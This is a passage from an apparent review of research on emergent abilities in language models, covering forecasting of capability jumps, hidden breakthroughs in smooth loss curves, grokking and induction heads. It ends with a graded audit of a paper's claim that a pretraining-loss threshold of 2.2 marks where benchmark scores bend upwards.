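Graphs show how accurate the Slice-and-Sandwich forecasts were, but no average error is reported. On MMLU, the method predicted the rise, while an ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy did not. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve was also reasonable but missed the acceleration. On the analogy task, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted a somewhat larger rise than occurred.

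The researchers made these forecasts after seeing the full curve. They used it to find the start of the jump, which they then used to decide which models to fit, and they chose the polynomial degrees knowing that both groups improve after the jump. A parabola fitted to scores that fall and then level off has to turn upwards, so the formula guarantees the recovery. Higher degrees forecast poorly, and on MMLU the degree-5 version failed when the largest models in the fit had about 1.6 times less compute. A preregistered test on a new benchmark, with the degrees and a rule for choosing the models fixed in advance, would show whether the method can predict a jump that nobody has seen.

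#### Jumps inside a smooth loss

A smooth average can also hide jumps. If a model learns 100 skills at different times, and each one suddenly lowers the average loss by 0.01, the average falls by 1 in total, but in steps too small to see on an ordinary graph. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for such steps by tracking the loss on each example separately and dividing each change in that loss among different directions of movement in the model's parameters.

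POLCA first looks for the directions in which the loss has the most curvature at each checkpoint. For each example and direction, it multiplies the slope of the loss by the distance the parameters moved, then adds a correction for curvature. Finally, it groups examples whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction, on the assumption that they depend on the same skill.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves separated them by digit position, so the model evidently learned different positions at different times. Grouping them by POLCA curves also separated them by whether the sum required a carry. The researchers report interpretable groups in English text too.

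This is good evidence that a smooth loss can conceal separate skills, but weaker evidence that the skills arrive abruptly. They date the start of a breakthrough at the time t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is the loss being studied and Δ is a fixed interval. They call a breakthrough hidden if, on average over a group, this point comes after the ordinary loss curve has become flat. Every curve has such a point, including a gradual one, so the formula finds a date whether or not there was a jump. (As printed, it also marks the end of a drop in loss and not the beginning.) A comparison with artificial gradual curves would supply the missing test.

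Results that recur across training runs are harder to dismiss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a study that tracked the loss on one million tokens through five runs. The loss on individual tokens sometimes rose or fell suddenly, and these changes came at consistent points across runs.

A smooth loss curve doesn't rule out a jump on a narrow task. However, a jump found by searching thousands of subsets is exploratory and needs to be confirmed on new questions and in another run.

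### A jump in only some training runs

If some runs at the same size succeed and others fail, the researcher should report the share of successful runs and their scores separately, as Zhao and colleagues recommend.

Training many models from scratch takes a lot of compute, but a researcher can instead continue training several times from one checkpoint, with a different data order each time. If half of the continuations from an early checkpoint learn the task, and all of those from a later checkpoint do, the outcome was still undecided at the early checkpoint and probably settled by the later one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that continuations from early checkpoints may reach quite different solutions, while those from later checkpoints tend to reach similar ones.

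The survey also treats separate groups of runs as a possible sign of a distinct internal mechanism, especially when the ability appears abruptly during training and at larger sizes. A researcher could then check whether the successful runs contain a mechanism that the failed ones lack.

### What internal evidence adds

A progress measure is a number, calculated from a model's internal workings, that changes continuously as a mechanism forms. It can show development before the model's answers change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The networks soon memorise the training examples, but their accuracy on new examples stays low until much later, when it suddenly rises. Researchers call this grokking. The mechanism that solves new examples grows gradually throughout the long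 plateau, and accuracy jumps when this mechanism takes over and the memorising parts disappear.

The jump in accuracy is real despite this gradual growth, because the model did fail on new examples and then succeed. Internal evidence shows what was changing during the plateau, while the behavioural scores show when those changes began to affect performance. In some controlled experiments, many parts of a network each developed gradually, and their combined effect produced a sharp change.

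The evidence is stronger when changing the mechanism also changes when the jump occurs. Induction heads are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. In models studied by Olsson and colleagues, they formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In the same period, the models became much better at using text far back in the context, although the overall loss showed only a small bump. When the researchers altered the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily, one-layer models gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier.

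The survey acknowledges that nearly all the evidence that internal changes can give early warning is retrospective. Researchers usually study the finished mechanism, design a measure for it and then apply that measure to earlier checkpoints. The survey also warns that the numerical results on grokking may not hold for large language model training. To make a forecast, a researcher would have to design the measure on one model, register the value at which the ability should appear, and then apply the measure to another model whose later checkpoints nobody has tested.

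### An audit of the threshold at 2.2

The evidence differs across the parts of Du and colleagues' claim. On MMLU and C-Eval, the target and both continuous metrics bend together, so the scoring rule is not the main cause of the bend. The measurements are also precise enough to support the claim of a flat stretch. At chance-level accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points for MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and 2.3 points for C-Eval, which has 1,346. Each of the three longer runs has roughly 60 to 70 checkpoints, so the bend did not come from a wide gap between tested points.

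GSM8K is different because the researchers scored it only by exact match. The decision table requires a second metric, so it can't be applied to GSM8K. The problems take several steps, and gradual progress on each step could produce a curve much like the published one. Sampling many answers from checkpoints with a loss above 2.2 would show whether success rates were already rising.

The four datasets that share a threshold are closer to two cases than four, because one is a translation of another and MMLU and C-Eval are both broad exams. This makes the agreement less surprising than Du and colleagues consider it. They also give no interval for the threshold. Its value of 2.2 applies only to their own text and tokenizer, and they warn against comparing losses from different training data.

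Nobody outside the project has reproduced the threshold in these results. The researchers checked two other families, Pythia and LLaMA, but the largest Pythia model was still at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and LLaMA's curves for those tests were not available. Wu and Lo's results from other families give partial support, since MMLU accuracy in their 56 models stayed low up to about 3 × 10²² training operations. They plotted accuracy against compute rather than loss, so their results support a late rise but don't confirm the loss at which it occurs.

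| Part of the claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU and C-Eval scores stay at chance and then bend upwards | Strong | Many questions and checkpoints; three runs agree |
| The all-or-nothing scoring of answers does not cause that bend | Strong | Both continuous metrics turn at the same loss |
| The bend shows new knowledge, not skill with lettered questions | Undecided | No scores for the text of the options |
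| The bend on GSM8K survives a change of metric | Untested | Exact match only |
| Loss predicts scores better than size or compute does | Moderate | Clear in this family, with support from two others on easier tasks |
| Nobody could predict the bend from models with higher loss | Untested | No forecast registered or attempted |

The paper provides moderate support for emergence as Wei and colleagues defined it. It shows a late bend on two exams that the choice of metric does not explain, but the rise after the bend is gradual, and the claim that extrapolation would have failed remains untested. The fine-tuning forecasts by Snell and colleagues suggest that researchers can sometimes predict such a bend. The support would be stronger if, in a new model family, the text margins bent at the same loss as the letter margins and a registered forecast from the earlier checkpoints failed to predict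 the bend.
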